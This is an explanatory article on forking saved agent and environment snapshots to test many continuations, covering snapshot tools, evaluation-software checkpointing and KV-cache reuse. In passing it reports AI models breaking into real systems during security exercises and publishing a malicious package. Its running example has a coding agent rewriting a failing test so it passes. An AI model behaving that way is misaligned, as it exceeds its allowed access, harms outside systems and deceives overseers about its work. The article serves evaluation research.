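# Forking saved agent and environment snapshots to branch many test continuations

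## Why testers start from the middle of a run

Forking is a method of testing AI agents. A tester saves the state of an agent's run partway through, restores that state many times, and lets each copy continue separately. Language models' output is partly random, so the copies usually diverge, and the tester sees a range of things the agent might do from that point. The method is most useful for long runs, where the behaviour under study may appear only after hours of work that the agent would otherwise have to repeat on every attempt.

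### How an agent run works

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or start a program, and it retains nothing between calls. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions, receives the results and continues. The program that runs this loop is the harness. It keeps the message history, which holds the task instructions, the model's replies and the results of its actions. At each step, the harness sends the history to the model, carries out any tool call in the reply (such as a request to run a command or edit a file), and adds the reply and the result to the history. It also enforces limits on steps, time or money. The actions take effect in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that works like a separate computer, so a bad command should not damage anything outside it.

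The harness also affects an agent's behaviour. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), a study of how to compare agents, defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, because each harness has its own rule for rebuilding the model's input from the history. One may send the whole history, while another sends only the most recent part or a summary. Under this definition, the same model in two harnesses is two agents, so a tester needs both the original model and the original harness to continue a run faithfully.

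Each reply is partly random because the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, using probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. A small difference in wording can lead to a different command and a different result, which stays in the history for the rest of the run. Testers can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but then repeated continuations would mostly be identical.

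Resampling a single turn can change whether an agent succeeds. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a test of this on agents that play a doctor working towards a diagnosis. The experimenters removed the final turn, in which the agent gives its diagnosis, and resampled it ten times from the same history. Depending on the model, 17 to 34% of the histories led to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. The experiment used only cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the share would probably be lower on an ordinary mix. But it resampled only one turn, and an agent in the middle of a run may have hundreds left.

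### What it costs to see the late part

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into it unaided. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models did so in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168; the older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. A tester who wants to know what the agent tends to do in hour fourteen has to wait and pay for the first thirteen hours again for every new observation.

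Costs also climb within a run. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a collection of long tasks for agents, models averaged 262.5 calls, 94 minutes and about $48 per task. The first hour accounted for 18% of all spending, the second for 31% and the third for 51%, because every step resends a history that keeps getting longer. A fork skips the calls before the saved point, but each call after it still resends the whole earlier history, so later steps remain expensive unless the tester can reuse some of the model's earlier computation.

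The cost also multiplies across tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of software repair tasks, and *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes stopping test runs early to save money, puts a single pass over it at several hundred dollars for a frontier model. A pass over a related benchmark with longer runs cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Developers may want dozens of passes while they work on a model.

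The behaviour that interests testers sometimes appears only late in a run. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. In the one that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It published a malicious software package, which outside machines installed, only at around action 1,400. A transcript like that records a single path, so it does not show how the model would have behaved at action 1,400 if a few random draws had gone differently.

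### A $100 run with $10 of interest

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a web application, and a full run costs $100. A full run starts from the beginning of the task and shares no earlier part with any other run. The agent spends the first $90 learning the code, installing packages, starting servers, reproducing the bug and trying a couple of fixes, but one of the project's tests still fails. The tester wants to see whether the agent will now keep looking for the cause, report that it has not succeeded, or rewrite the test so that it passes. The part of the run that shows this costs the remaining $10.

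The prefix is everything in the run until the $90 mark, in particular the message history. By then, a lot has also built up outside the history. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a debugging agent in a similar position that has accumulated changed files, installed packages, running processes, browser state, login credentials, logs and caches. A snapshot is a stored copy of a run's state at one moment, from which the tester can restore the run. To fork is to start two or more separate runs from one snapshot, and people also call each of those runs a fork. A continuation is what the agent and its environment do after the fork, until the end of the test.

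So the tester pays $100 once, takes a snapshot at the $90 mark, and then pays about $10, plus storage and restoring costs, each time the agent faces the failing test again. The agent finds the real bug in one continuation, gives up and says so in another, and edits the test in a third. Ten of these continuations may be worth less than ten full runs, because all ten share the same past.

A snapshot is useful only if its files and conversation come from the same point in the run. *SPROUT* (2026), a system that trains software agents by branching their runs, forks from the end of a turn only if it copied the files after all of that turn's tool calls had finished and can recover the conversation through their results. Without such a rule, the history might record that the agent has already changed a configuration file while the restored sandbox holds the old version. A tester could easily mistake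 the agent's resulting confusion for a trait. Each fork also needs its own writable sandbox so that one continuation's edits don't appear in another.

### Restarting, resuming and writing a history by hand

Forking is easy to confuse with other things testers do.

Testers usually get more observations by restarting the task. The agent begins in a clean sandbox and works to the end, and the tester repeats this as often as the budget allows. DAPLab observes that most sandbox software mainly supports this approach. Restarting varies the early part of the run as well as the late part. Some full runs of the coding agent would fix the bug for $40 and never encounter the test that keeps failing. Others would encounter it after reading different files and forming different ideas about the cause. Full runs can therefore show how often this agent rewrites tests when given this task. Forks from one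 snapshot show how often it does so from that point, but not how often it reaches that point, however many forks the tester runs.

Resuming a run after a crash uses almost the same machinery as forking, but for a different purpose. AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains how Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, can save an agent's messages, chosen folders in its sandbox and the event history at intervals, then resume a crashed run from the latest save. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* describes a similar feature in Hawk, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses to run tests that can last several days. If a Hawk run crashes before its first save, it starts again from the beginning. Both documents use the word "checkpoint" for what is here called a snapshot. A resumed run is still one run with one outcome, whereas forking produces several continuations from the same saved state.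 Inspect deletes the saved states by default when the run finishes, so a tester who wants to fork from them afterwards needs to change a setting to keep them.

A tester could also avoid spending the $90 by writing the history by hand, with a few invented messages and an invented failing test, and then making a real call to the model. This is very cheap and gives the tester exactly the situation they want, but that situation may not resemble anything the agent would get itself into. Research on error recovery has had the same problem. Most earlier benchmarks inserted a fault, such as a function that stops working, and observed what the agent did next. Such faults are visible, while an agent's own mistakes often are not. For example, *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) describes an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets back a message reporting success. The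 paper instead uses 129 snapshots taken just after errors that agents made in their own attempts at tasks, restored for 12 models, for 5,760 continuations in all.

Even that leaves some artificial elements. Most of those continuations put a model into a history that a different model had produced, which is fair for comparing models from a common starting point but less suitable for learning how a model handles its own mistakes. Tests that start from real transcripts can also include invented material. When Anthropic studied its incidents, it sampled new continuations from real transcripts but did not restore the original environment, so for continuations of several turns it had a Claude model make up the tool results. Anthropic lists this as a limitation because the simulated results cannot reproduce the environment perfectly and may lead to unrepresentative behaviour.

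### Three questions for a set of forks

People fork runs for different reasons, and a set of continuations that serves one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

The most obvious reason is to estimate how often something happens. If the coding agent rewrites the test in 12 of 40 continuations, the estimate is 30%, given that prefix. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, make this precise for success at a task. They write h_t for the history after t steps, B for the total number of steps allowed and π for the agent, and define the value of a prefix as

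V(h_t) = Pr[Y = 1 | h_t, π, budget B − t],

where Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. In words, this is the chance that the agent succeeds if it carries on from here with the steps it has left. The same definition works for any outcome the tester can score, rewriting a test included. Everything to the right of the bar is a condition, though, and changing the agent, the prefix or the remaining budget changes the number.

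A tester may instead want to know whether something can happen at all. One example is enough to settle that, however rarely it happens. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic sampled other continuations, the model kept attacking in most of them, and the company concluded that the original ending "may have been a lucky outcome". From the original transcript alone, the model would appear to behave well once it has the facts.

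The reverse is much harder to show. Shen and colleagues look for the point in a failed run after which the agent has essentially no chance of success. They draw up to 24 continuations from a candidate point and certify it only if a 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate falls below 15%. A certified point could therefore still have a 10% success rate. That may be acceptable for deciding when to restart a coding agent, but it would offer little reassurance if the event were credential theft.

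The two aims also conflict in practice. A tester looking for a single example of bad behaviour should pick the most suspicious snapshots and keep returning to whichever looks most promising, but doing this when estimating a rate would bias the estimate.

The last reason to start mid-run is to learn what in the prefix causes the behaviour. Testers can fork from successive points and see where the odds change. Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using about 331 continuations per run. In one run, the agent's successes fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. An AI judge or a human reading the transcript will usually blame a different step. Of 188 answers from four AI judges, only 7 named the step with the largest drop, which typically came a little over a quarter of the way through the run. That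 step is hard to identify exactly even with hundreds of continuations, which partly explains why so few answers matched. But at about two thirds of the steps the judges blamed, the estimated chance of success did not fall at all.

The other approach is to change something in the prefix and compare the continuations. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet. Moderate hints made the model more likely to acknowledge that possibility but did not significantly change its actions. When a line in a tool's output made this unambiguous, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

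Testers need some comparison of this sort if they want to know what caused a behavior. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that cutting off a model's written reasoning and sampling new endings has become the standard way to study what that reasoning does, but objects that such studies estimate what a prefix leads to without measuring how the model would have done with no prefix. The objection also applies to the coding agent. A 30% rate of rewriting the test, measured at the $90 mark, might reflect the long and frustrating history. It might equally be this agent's usual rate with any failing test, in which case the tester could have measured it for much less than $100.

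## Saving and copying the environment

A fork from the coding agent's $90 mark is only useful if the restored copy works as the original did. The model's weights don't change during a run, so the tester doesn't need to save them. Almost everything else that the next step depends on has changed since the start, and the tester has to decide how much of it to save.

### What sits outside the model

Files are the most obvious part of the environment. They include the repository with the agent's edits, as well as installed packages, logs and temporary files elsewhere on the disk. They remain on the disk when programs stop, so they are fairly easy to copy.

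Running processes do not survive this way. A process is a running program, such as the web server that the coding agent started. Its state, which includes the contents of its memory, its open files and its network connections, is lost when it ends. The shell, which runs the agent's typed commands, is also a process. It holds the current directory, any variables the agent has set and a list of background jobs. DAPLab underestimated this part at first. An interactive shell depends on its terminal device, so restoring the shell without its terminal does not work.

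The harness keeps its own records, usually outside the sandbox. These include the message history, any summary that has replaced older messages, and a count of the steps, tokens and time used so far. If a restore reset that count, every fork would start with a full budget. Shen and colleagues define a prefix's value in terms of the remaining budget, so the tester would no longer be measuring that value.

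Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured what happens when a restore omits some of this state. They took 50 tasks that an agent had already solved from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They interrupted each run once at a random point and recovered it with only part of its state. When they replayed the agent's recorded actions, so that it could not adapt, 6% of the tasks still succeeded with the conversation alone and 48% with the conversation and the files. With a live model choosing the actions, the figures were 28% and 34%. A live agent can rebuild some of what is missing, but its repairs can also make the run worse.

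In the paper's main evaluation, recovery worked on 8 to 13% of Terminal-Bench tasks when only the conversation was restored, on 28 to 42% when files were restored too, and on all of them when processes were also restored. Terminal-Bench relies heavily on the shell, so an incomplete restore probably does less harm to agents that mostly edit text. Even if a live agent recovers from a faulty restore, the run is a problem for a tester because it partly reflects how the agent responded to the fault.

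### Why files and processes must match

Suppose the coding agent raises a timeout in a settings file at step 50 and restarts the web server, and the tester then wants to go back to step 40. If the tester restores only the files, the settings file will show the old timeout, but the running server will still use the new one. A test that should fail will then pass, and the agent will find nothing on disk that explains why.

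If the tester restores only the processes, the server's memory returns to its state at step 40, but the disk keeps the edits from step 50. When the server next loads code that isn't already in memory, it gets the newer version. It then runs a mixture of old and new code that never existed in the original run.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes both mismatches and notes that saving the two layers separately can also cause them. A system might copy the disk slightly before or after the memory, or restart a process before restoring the right files.

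The best time for a snapshot is therefore between turns, when the agent's last command has finished and the harness is waiting for the model's next reply. This wait is usually longer than a snapshot needs. In a sample of only 17 turns, *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) found that model calls averaged 5.4 seconds and commands 0.2 seconds.

The conversation also has to match the saved environment, so *SPROUT* forks only at the end of a turn. If a model requests several tool calls in one reply, it has no conversation to continue from when only the first has run, because the reply already includes the others.

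### Ways to return to an earlier state

Replay needs the least storage. The tester saves only the list of actions, starts a clean sandbox and runs them again in order. This needs no model calls, since the replies are already recorded, but it takes longer the further into the run the tester goes. Dong and colleagues found that returning to a state by copying the original files and replaying took 14.2 seconds on average. Rerunning the actions took 51% of that time, restarting the agent program and reloading its indexes took 45%, and copying files took 4%. Those runs were at most 15 steps deep, so a replay of 1,400 actions could take far longer. Replay may also produce a slightly different state, with new timestamps and process numbers or a newer version of a downloaded package.

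Copying directories avoids rerunning anything, but the time and storage needed grow with the total size of the directories, including files the agent never touched. Yu and colleagues report that a full copy of a 5.8 GB sandbox takes about 53 seconds and 8.3 GB, so three extra copies would take almost 25 GB.

Containers can save files with less overhead. A container's filesystem is a stack of layers, with a read-only image at the bottom and a writable layer on top that holds any changes. Committing the container stores the top layer as part of a new image, from which other containers can start. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a commit took about 0.7 seconds, whether the image was 42 MB or 5.8 GB. But the new container starts without the old one's running programs. DAPLab lists the shell context, services, background jobs and network sockets among what a commit drops.

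A tester can save the processes by dumping their memory. CRIU, a Linux tool, stops the processes, writes their memory, threads and open files to disk, and later rebuilds them from that record. The files themselves still need a separate snapshot. Dumping also gets slow when many sandboxes share a machine. Wu and colleagues found that 16 simultaneous dumps of 128 MB took 1.3 seconds and 64 dumps of 1 GB took 47 seconds, while file snapshots on the same kind of machine stayed within 22 milliseconds.

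A virtual machine snapshot saves the memory of the whole simulated computer, including its operating system, and sandbox services pair it with a snapshot of the disk. The tester does not have to work out which processes to save, and the snapshot automatically includes the terminal. But it also includes much state unrelated to the task. The machine usually has to pause during the snapshot, and it must start responding again after a restore.

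The fastest approach is to keep a frozen process in memory and duplicate it when needed. Unix-like operating systems have long provided the fork() call for this. It duplicates only one process, so it cannot fork an agent's run on its own. It is fast because it copies hardly any memory. The operating system divides memory into small pages, typically 4 KB, and keeps a table of where each process's pages are. When a process calls fork(), the operating system copies this table, so both processes use the same physical memory, and marks the pages as read-only. When either process tries to change a page, the operating system gives that process a private copy to change.

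With copy-on-write, several copies share the same stored data, and the system duplicates only the parts that one of them changes. If a tool occupies 5 GB and each of ten copies changes 100 MB, the ten copies need about 6 GB in total instead of 50 GB. Layered filesystems do this for files by giving each fork of a run its own writable layer on top of read-only layers that all the forks share.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a copy made with fork() contains only the thread that made the call and loses other details, such as the original process numbers. A tool with background threads can crash or hang as a result. The frozen original also takes up memory for as long as the tester wants to return to it, and it is lost if the machine restarts.

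### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox around the finding that an agent changes little of its sandbox at each step. They studied software repair runs in which a search program tries several next steps from a promising state and backtracks when they fail. An average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file state. Any method that copies the whole sandbox at every step therefore mostly copies unchanged data.

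DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers, much like a container's. To take a snapshot, it makes the current writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable one on top. To restore a snapshot, it selects the stack recorded for it and adds a new writable layer. Neither operation copies any files. The standard Linux layered filesystem fixes its stack at mount time and cannot change it while a process has files open, as a live agent usually does. DeltaBox removes that restriction and switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds. When the agent edits a file from an older layer, the system copies only the 4 KB blocks that the edit overwrites.

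To save a process, the agent program calls fork() after it finishes an action. DeltaBox freezes the copy and keeps it as a template, while CRIU writes a dump to disk in the background as a fallback. To return to that point, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the file layers and forks the template. It sends the new process no commands until both the files and the process are ready. A separate program holds the connections to the model, because duplicating a process in the middle of a network exchange would break the connection for both copies.

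A snapshot takes 10.83 milliseconds of work, all done while the agent waits for the model. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory, restoring from the dump takes 9.29 milliseconds. The comparison below covers the same software repair runs. E2B and CubeSandbox run each sandbox as a virtual machine, and Dong and colleagues installed both on their own hardware.

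| Method | Snapshot (ms) | Restore (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| File copy and replay | 313 | 14,221 |
| Virtual machine memory and disk snapshots | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU dump and file snapshots | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |

The snapshot time for file copy and replay is for one clean copy of the repository at the start of each run.

These delays add up in a search that keeps backtracking. Each run involved about 26 snapshots and 28 restores. DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time that the model and its actions took, whereas E2B added 64 to 86% and CubeSandbox 74 to 104%.

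DeltaBox can also start many copies at once, which is closer to what a tester does with forks. Dong and colleagues made up to 64 copies from one template, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. Every copy had its own writable file layer and shared the template's memory until the copy changed something. When the timing covered the whole process, including each copy reading back and verifying 64 MB of inherited memory, DeltaBox was 10.4 to 24.7 times faster than the two virtual machine systems.

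This speed matters little if each of 40 continuations takes an hour, because the difference between a 2-millisecond restore and a 14-second one is small by comparison. It matters more when continuations are very short or when the tester takes a snapshot after every turn. Snapshots after every turn are useful because a tester often learns which moment was interesting only by reading the finished run, and can fork from that moment only if a snapshot of it exists.

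Keeping every snapshot ready can use a lot of memory. In one DeltaBox test, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 snapshots when the system discarded nothing. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete snapshots that the search can no longer reach. A tester who wants to keep every moment available could still use the slower dumps on disk.

DeltaBox is also fast partly because it saves less of the environment. All the copies run inside one virtual machine and share its operating system kernel and any files outside the task's repository, which DeltaBox does not save or restore. That is reasonable for code repair. But in a test of whether an agent tampers with its surroundings, one continuation might affect another through the shared kernel or files, so a separate virtual machine for each continuation would be safer. Programs with several threads or child processes cannot use the fast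 route, so DeltaBox restores them from the CRIU dump. Like any system that works only inside the sandbox, DeltaBox cannot undo a change on a remote server.

### Designs that save less or more

Wu and colleagues' system, Crab, reduces the work of saving by skipping turns that leave nothing a later recovery would need. Over 75% of the turns in their runs were of this kind, often because the agent had only read a file. Such turns are hard to identify from the command. Shell commands made up 60% of tool calls, and a line that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or starts a server. Crab therefore watches for changes to files and processes at the operating-system level, then decides whether to save files, processes, both or neither.

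With one crash per task, Crab's runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes and no snapshots. Taking full snapshots after every turn made runs take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine. This time saving matters mainly to organisations that run many agents at the same time.

*SPROUT* avoids saving process memory because its harness runs each command to completion and forbids background processes. Nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, so everything that carries over is on the disk or in the conversation. After each turn, *SPROUT* saves the changes to the whole disk, not just the project folder. To fork, it starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk, recovers the matching conversation and gives the new run its own copy-on-write layer.

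This solution suits an agent that edits code and runs tests, but it wouldn't suit the coding agent in the running example, which keeps a web server running between commands. A tester could forbid that too. However, the harness is part of the agent, and an agent that isn't allowed to leave a server running could approach the task differently from the one that will be deployed.

Guo and colleagues built TimeTravelContainer to copy everything in a running container, including its processes, memory, files and internal network state. It runs the container on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel. Because gVisor keeps track of the processes, files and connections, TimeTravelContainer can duplicate them together and share the memory through copy-on-write. It needs no administrator rights or changes to the host's kernel, so it can run on shared computers where a tester could not install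 something like DeltaBox's modified filesystem.

One test of forking used chip design software, which takes a long time to load and holds gigabytes of data that rarely change. Saving a session and loading it into a new copy of the program took 86.5 seconds on one design, and forking the running session took 1.03 seconds. On a larger design the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds.

The memory saving depended on how much the copies did after the fork. For the smaller design, six copies needed 70% less memory than six separate sessions right after the fork, and 56% less once each had made its own edits. For the larger design, the saving fell from 72% to 34%. The experiments replayed fixed sequences of tool commands without a language model, so they show how well the copying works but not whether an agent behaves normally afterwards.

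Yu and colleagues' system, Shepherd, is more a way to organise saved states than a faster way to save or copy each one. It records each model call, tool call and file change as an entry in a branching history, much as Git tracks versions of code. A supervising program can return to any entry and start a new branch from it. Forking took 134 to 143 milliseconds for sandboxes from 42 MB to 5.8 GB, about a fifth of the time a container commit took.

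Yu and colleagues timed an operation that adds a new file layer inside the same container, although they describe a fork as capturing the agent's files and processes together. To check that a restore was correct, they compared only the working directory. Their timings are therefore not directly comparable with those of systems that restore process memory. The layered filesystem is also limited to about 60 layers, so a run that takes a snapshot at every turn would have to merge old layers periodically.

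A tester may want to try the same agent on more than one of these designs. DAPLab's StateFork provides a common set of commands for creating, saving and restoring a sandbox, which work with Docker containers, CRIU, virtual machines, gVisor and DAPLab's own Waypoint. Waypoint combines layered files, CRIU dumps and a persistent shell session.

DAPLab used StateFork to run one search algorithm on Terminal-Bench with different ways of saving state. With Docker, which saved only files, the search did about as well as running the agent 20 times from the start, which solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. A setup that saved files and process memory but lost the terminal session did worse than Docker. DAPLab attributes this to slower snapshots and to agents becoming confused by the missing session. With Waypoint, the search matched the 20 fresh runs in under ten minutes and eventually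 beat them. The comparison does not separate the effect of faster snapshots from that of more complete ones, but it suggests that saving more state can fail to help if something the agent relies on is still missing.

### What Inspect and Hawk save

Many testers will start with the snapshot feature in their evaluation software. AISI's Inspect saves the messages, folders, event history, any other agent state that the harness has registered, and a running total of tokens, cost, turns and time. From the sandbox, it saves only the user's home directory unless the tester names other folders. It always leaves out folders named ".cache", process memory and open connections.

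Inspect takes snapshots only if the tester turns the feature on, and by default it then takes one every 500,000 tokens. Testers can also set an interval in turns or minutes, or have the agent's code request each snapshot. Inspect always waits for the current turn to end, so a command that runs for ten minutes can delay a snapshot by that long. Testers who expect to fork from just before a particular action would do best to save after every turn.

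To resume, Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, runs the task's setup script and restores the saved folders. The coding agent would recover any edits in a saved folder, but packages it had installed elsewhere would be missing and its web server would no longer be running. AISI leaves the agent to deal with this. That is a sensible compromise after a crash, when the alternative is to lose hours of work. In a set of forks, though, every continuation would begin with the same disruption that the original run never had.

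Inspect also will not restore some kinds of files, for security reasons. One is a setuid program, which runs with its owner's privileges instead of those of the user who starts it. If an agent creates one in a saved folder, as could easily happen in a hacking test, Inspect cannot resume the run at all.

METR's Hawk uses the same mechanism, which is also off by default. When turned on, it saves a snapshot every ten minutes. The snapshot contains the conversation but no files or processes from the sandbox, unless the task or the tester names folders to save. When Wu and colleagues restored only the conversation, recovery succeeded on only 8 to 13% of tasks. Most agents also lack the code that triggers snapshots, and for those agents Hawk takes none and gives no warning. METR advises checking on a short run first.

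Both organisations' documentation describes resuming but not forking. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that from 31 October, Inspect also resumes from the latest snapshot when it retries a run after an error. The entries for releases from 9 to 31 October list no way to start several continuations from one snapshot. A tester who wants to do that with Inspect would have to write the forking step separately.

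## Reusing the conversation prefix and the key-value cache

Copying the sandbox gives each fork its own files and processes, but the model also has to process the conversation before it can continue. At the coding agent's $90 mark, the message history might be 100,000 tokens long. Processing it from scratch at every step of every continuation would waste much of what the tester saved by forking. Serving software (the programs that run a model and answer requests) avoids most of this work with a key-value cache, or KV cache, which stores results the model has already computed for earlier tokens.

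### What the cache holds

Language models use a calculation called attention to connect each token with the ones before it. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out how it works. In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares token i's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including i, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of the values under those weights:

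a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_t exp(q_i · k_t / √d)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the number of entries in each, a_ij is the weight on token j, and both sums run over tokens 1 to i. To generate another token, the model computes one new query, key and value, but it also needs the keys and values of every earlier token, which the KV cache stores.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Juravsky, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hydragen* that sequences that begin with the same tokens therefore have identical keys and values for that part. Sixteen forks from one snapshot can read from a single copy of the prefix's cache. But if a tester changes one word near the start of the history, the keys and values of every later token change too, even where the text is the same.

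### Saving the transcript is enough

To restore a run, the tester needs the saved sandbox, the transcript (the message history as text), the tool definitions and the model settings. The server can rebuild the KV cache from the last three at any time. A harness can't recover the messages from the cache, because the cache holds only numbers that one particular model computed.

Rebuilding the cache is also faster than the original run. The model generated its replies one token at a time, but it can process their tokens in parallel once they are in the history. Losing the cache therefore means running one parallel pass over the prefix, without redoing any of the agent's earlier work.

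A different model has to make that pass itself, even with the same transcript. So do fine-tuned versions of one model. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared base model. Ordinary prefix caching stores a separate cache for each adapter, according to *ForkKV* (2026), which instead splits the cache into a large part that all the adapters share and a small part for each one. That could help a tester fork several fine-tuned versions from one history. When memory is plentiful, though, ordinary caching performs well and the split mostly adds overhead.

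Sharing a cache doesn't make the continuations more alike, because the cache covers only the tokens up to the fork and the server still draws each new token at random.

### Storing a shared prefix once

The cache for one token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 is for keys and values, and heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer. A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, per token. A 100,000-token prefix then takes 26.2 GB. Suppose a tester starts sixteen forks from it and each adds 5,000 tokens. The new tokens take 1.3 GB per fork, or 21 GB in all. If the forks share the prefix, they need about 47 GB in total. If each has its own copy, they need about 440 GB, far more than one graphics processor (GPU) holds.

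Most serving software could not share a cache in this way before 2023. It reserved one continuous block of memory for each sequence, large enough for the maximum length the sequence might reach. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38% of the cache memory in the systems they tested held actual tokens. They designed PagedAttention to fix this and built the serving program vLLM around it.

PagedAttention borrows the idea of memory pages from operating systems. It splits the cache into blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens and can sit anywhere in memory. It keeps a table for each sequence that lists its blocks in order, and it counts how many sequences use each block. Suppose a block holds four tokens and a prefix has seven. The prefix fills one block and leaves one free slot in a second. Two forks start with tables that point to these same two blocks, so each block has a count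 of 2. When fork A generates a token, the new entry belongs in the free slot. Because the count is above 1, vLLM copies that block, gives the copy to A and lowers the original's count to 1. Fork B can then write to the original. This is copy-on-write, as with the sandbox's memory, and a fork copies at most the last, partly full block of its prefix.

vLLM handles this sharing easily when one request asks for several samples. Forks of an agent send separate requests, often minutes apart, so the server also needs a way to recognise a prefix that it has processed before. *SGLang* (2023) introduced RadixAttention for this. It keeps the cache in a radix tree, in which each branch stands for a run of tokens. A new request follows the tree from the root for as long as its tokens match, and the model processes only the rest. Forks from one snapshot share a trunk and split into branches where their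 replies differ. A fork of a fork works the same way.

These methods save memory and avoid recomputing the prefix, but the GPU still has to read the prefix's keys and values from memory for every token that every fork generates. With many forks, this reading can take up most of the time. Hydragen, the method of Juravsky and colleagues, computes attention over the shared prefix separately from attention over each fork's own tokens. If o_p and o_s are the outputs for the two parts, and Z_p and Z_s are the sums of exponentials from the bottom of the attention formula, the full result is

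o = (Z_p o_p + Z_s o_s) / (Z_p + Z_s).

The result is exactly what ordinary attention would give, but the GPU can handle all the forks' queries together in the prefix part, so it reads the prefix once for the whole group.

Hydragen generated up to 32 times as many tokens per second as the early-2024 version of vLLM on a 13-billion-parameter model. The largest gains came with 1,024 simultaneous continuations and a shared prefix of about 16,000 tokens. With few continuations, the two systems ran at similar speeds. The gain also shrinks as each continuation adds its own tokens, so sixteen long agent runs would benefit much less.

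Current serving systems build on these ideas. vLLM now recognises repeated prefixes automatically. *RadixFlow* (2026) studies serving for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with other kinds, and cites SGLang's current use of a single radix tree to cache prefixes for these models. *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an explicit fork operation that raises the reference counts on the prefix's blocks and allocates new memory only for new tokens. If a fork has to run on another machine, the system sends the cache unless it estimates that recomputing it would be faster. Sending the 26 GB prefix above over a 25 GB-per-second link would take about a second.

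### What hosted models charge for rereading

Many testers use models through a company's programming interface (API) and cannot directly control the cache. Each request is independent, so the model has to process the prefix again on every turn, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains for users of its coding agent Claude Code. Customers pay for the prefix each time, but companies charge much less for the part they can take from a cache.

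Anthropic has a separate reference for developers, also titled *Prompt caching*, and OpenAI publishes its own price list. In late November 2026 their prices in dollars per million tokens included these:

| Model | Ordinary input | Short-lived cache write | Long-lived cache write | Cached read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 16.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 0.20 |
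| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 12.50 | 25.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

Anthropic keeps a short-lived cache write for 5 minutes and a long-lived one for an hour. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes and at least 12 hours. Both charge the write price for the cached tokens instead of the ordinary input price, not on top of it. Output gets no discount and costs five times as much as ordinary input on all four models.

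Sixteen forks of a 100,000-token prefix on Claude Opus 5.5, with 50 model calls in each, make 800 calls. Without caching, rereading the prefix costs $0.40 per call, or $320 in total. With caching, the tester pays $0.50 to write the prefix once and $0.02 for each later call, or about $16.50 in total. The tester still pays for the agent's new messages and output, so the whole bill falls by a smaller percentage. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs by 41 to 80% on 500 agent sessions with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those sessions shared 10,000 tokens of instructions, and a longer shared prefix would probably save a larger fraction.

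The tester gets these savings only if the prefix stays exactly the same. Anthropic requires identical text and images up to the end of the cached part. It reads the tool definitions first, then the system instructions, then the messages, and a change at any point makes the cache unusable for everything after it. OpenAI also requires the whole prefix to match exactly. A timestamp in the instructions breaks the match, and so does a program that writes the fields of a tool call in a different order each time. Changing the model also breaks it, and changing how much the model reasons before it answers can too. If the harness summarises one fork's long history to shorten it, that fork no longer shares the summarised part with the others.

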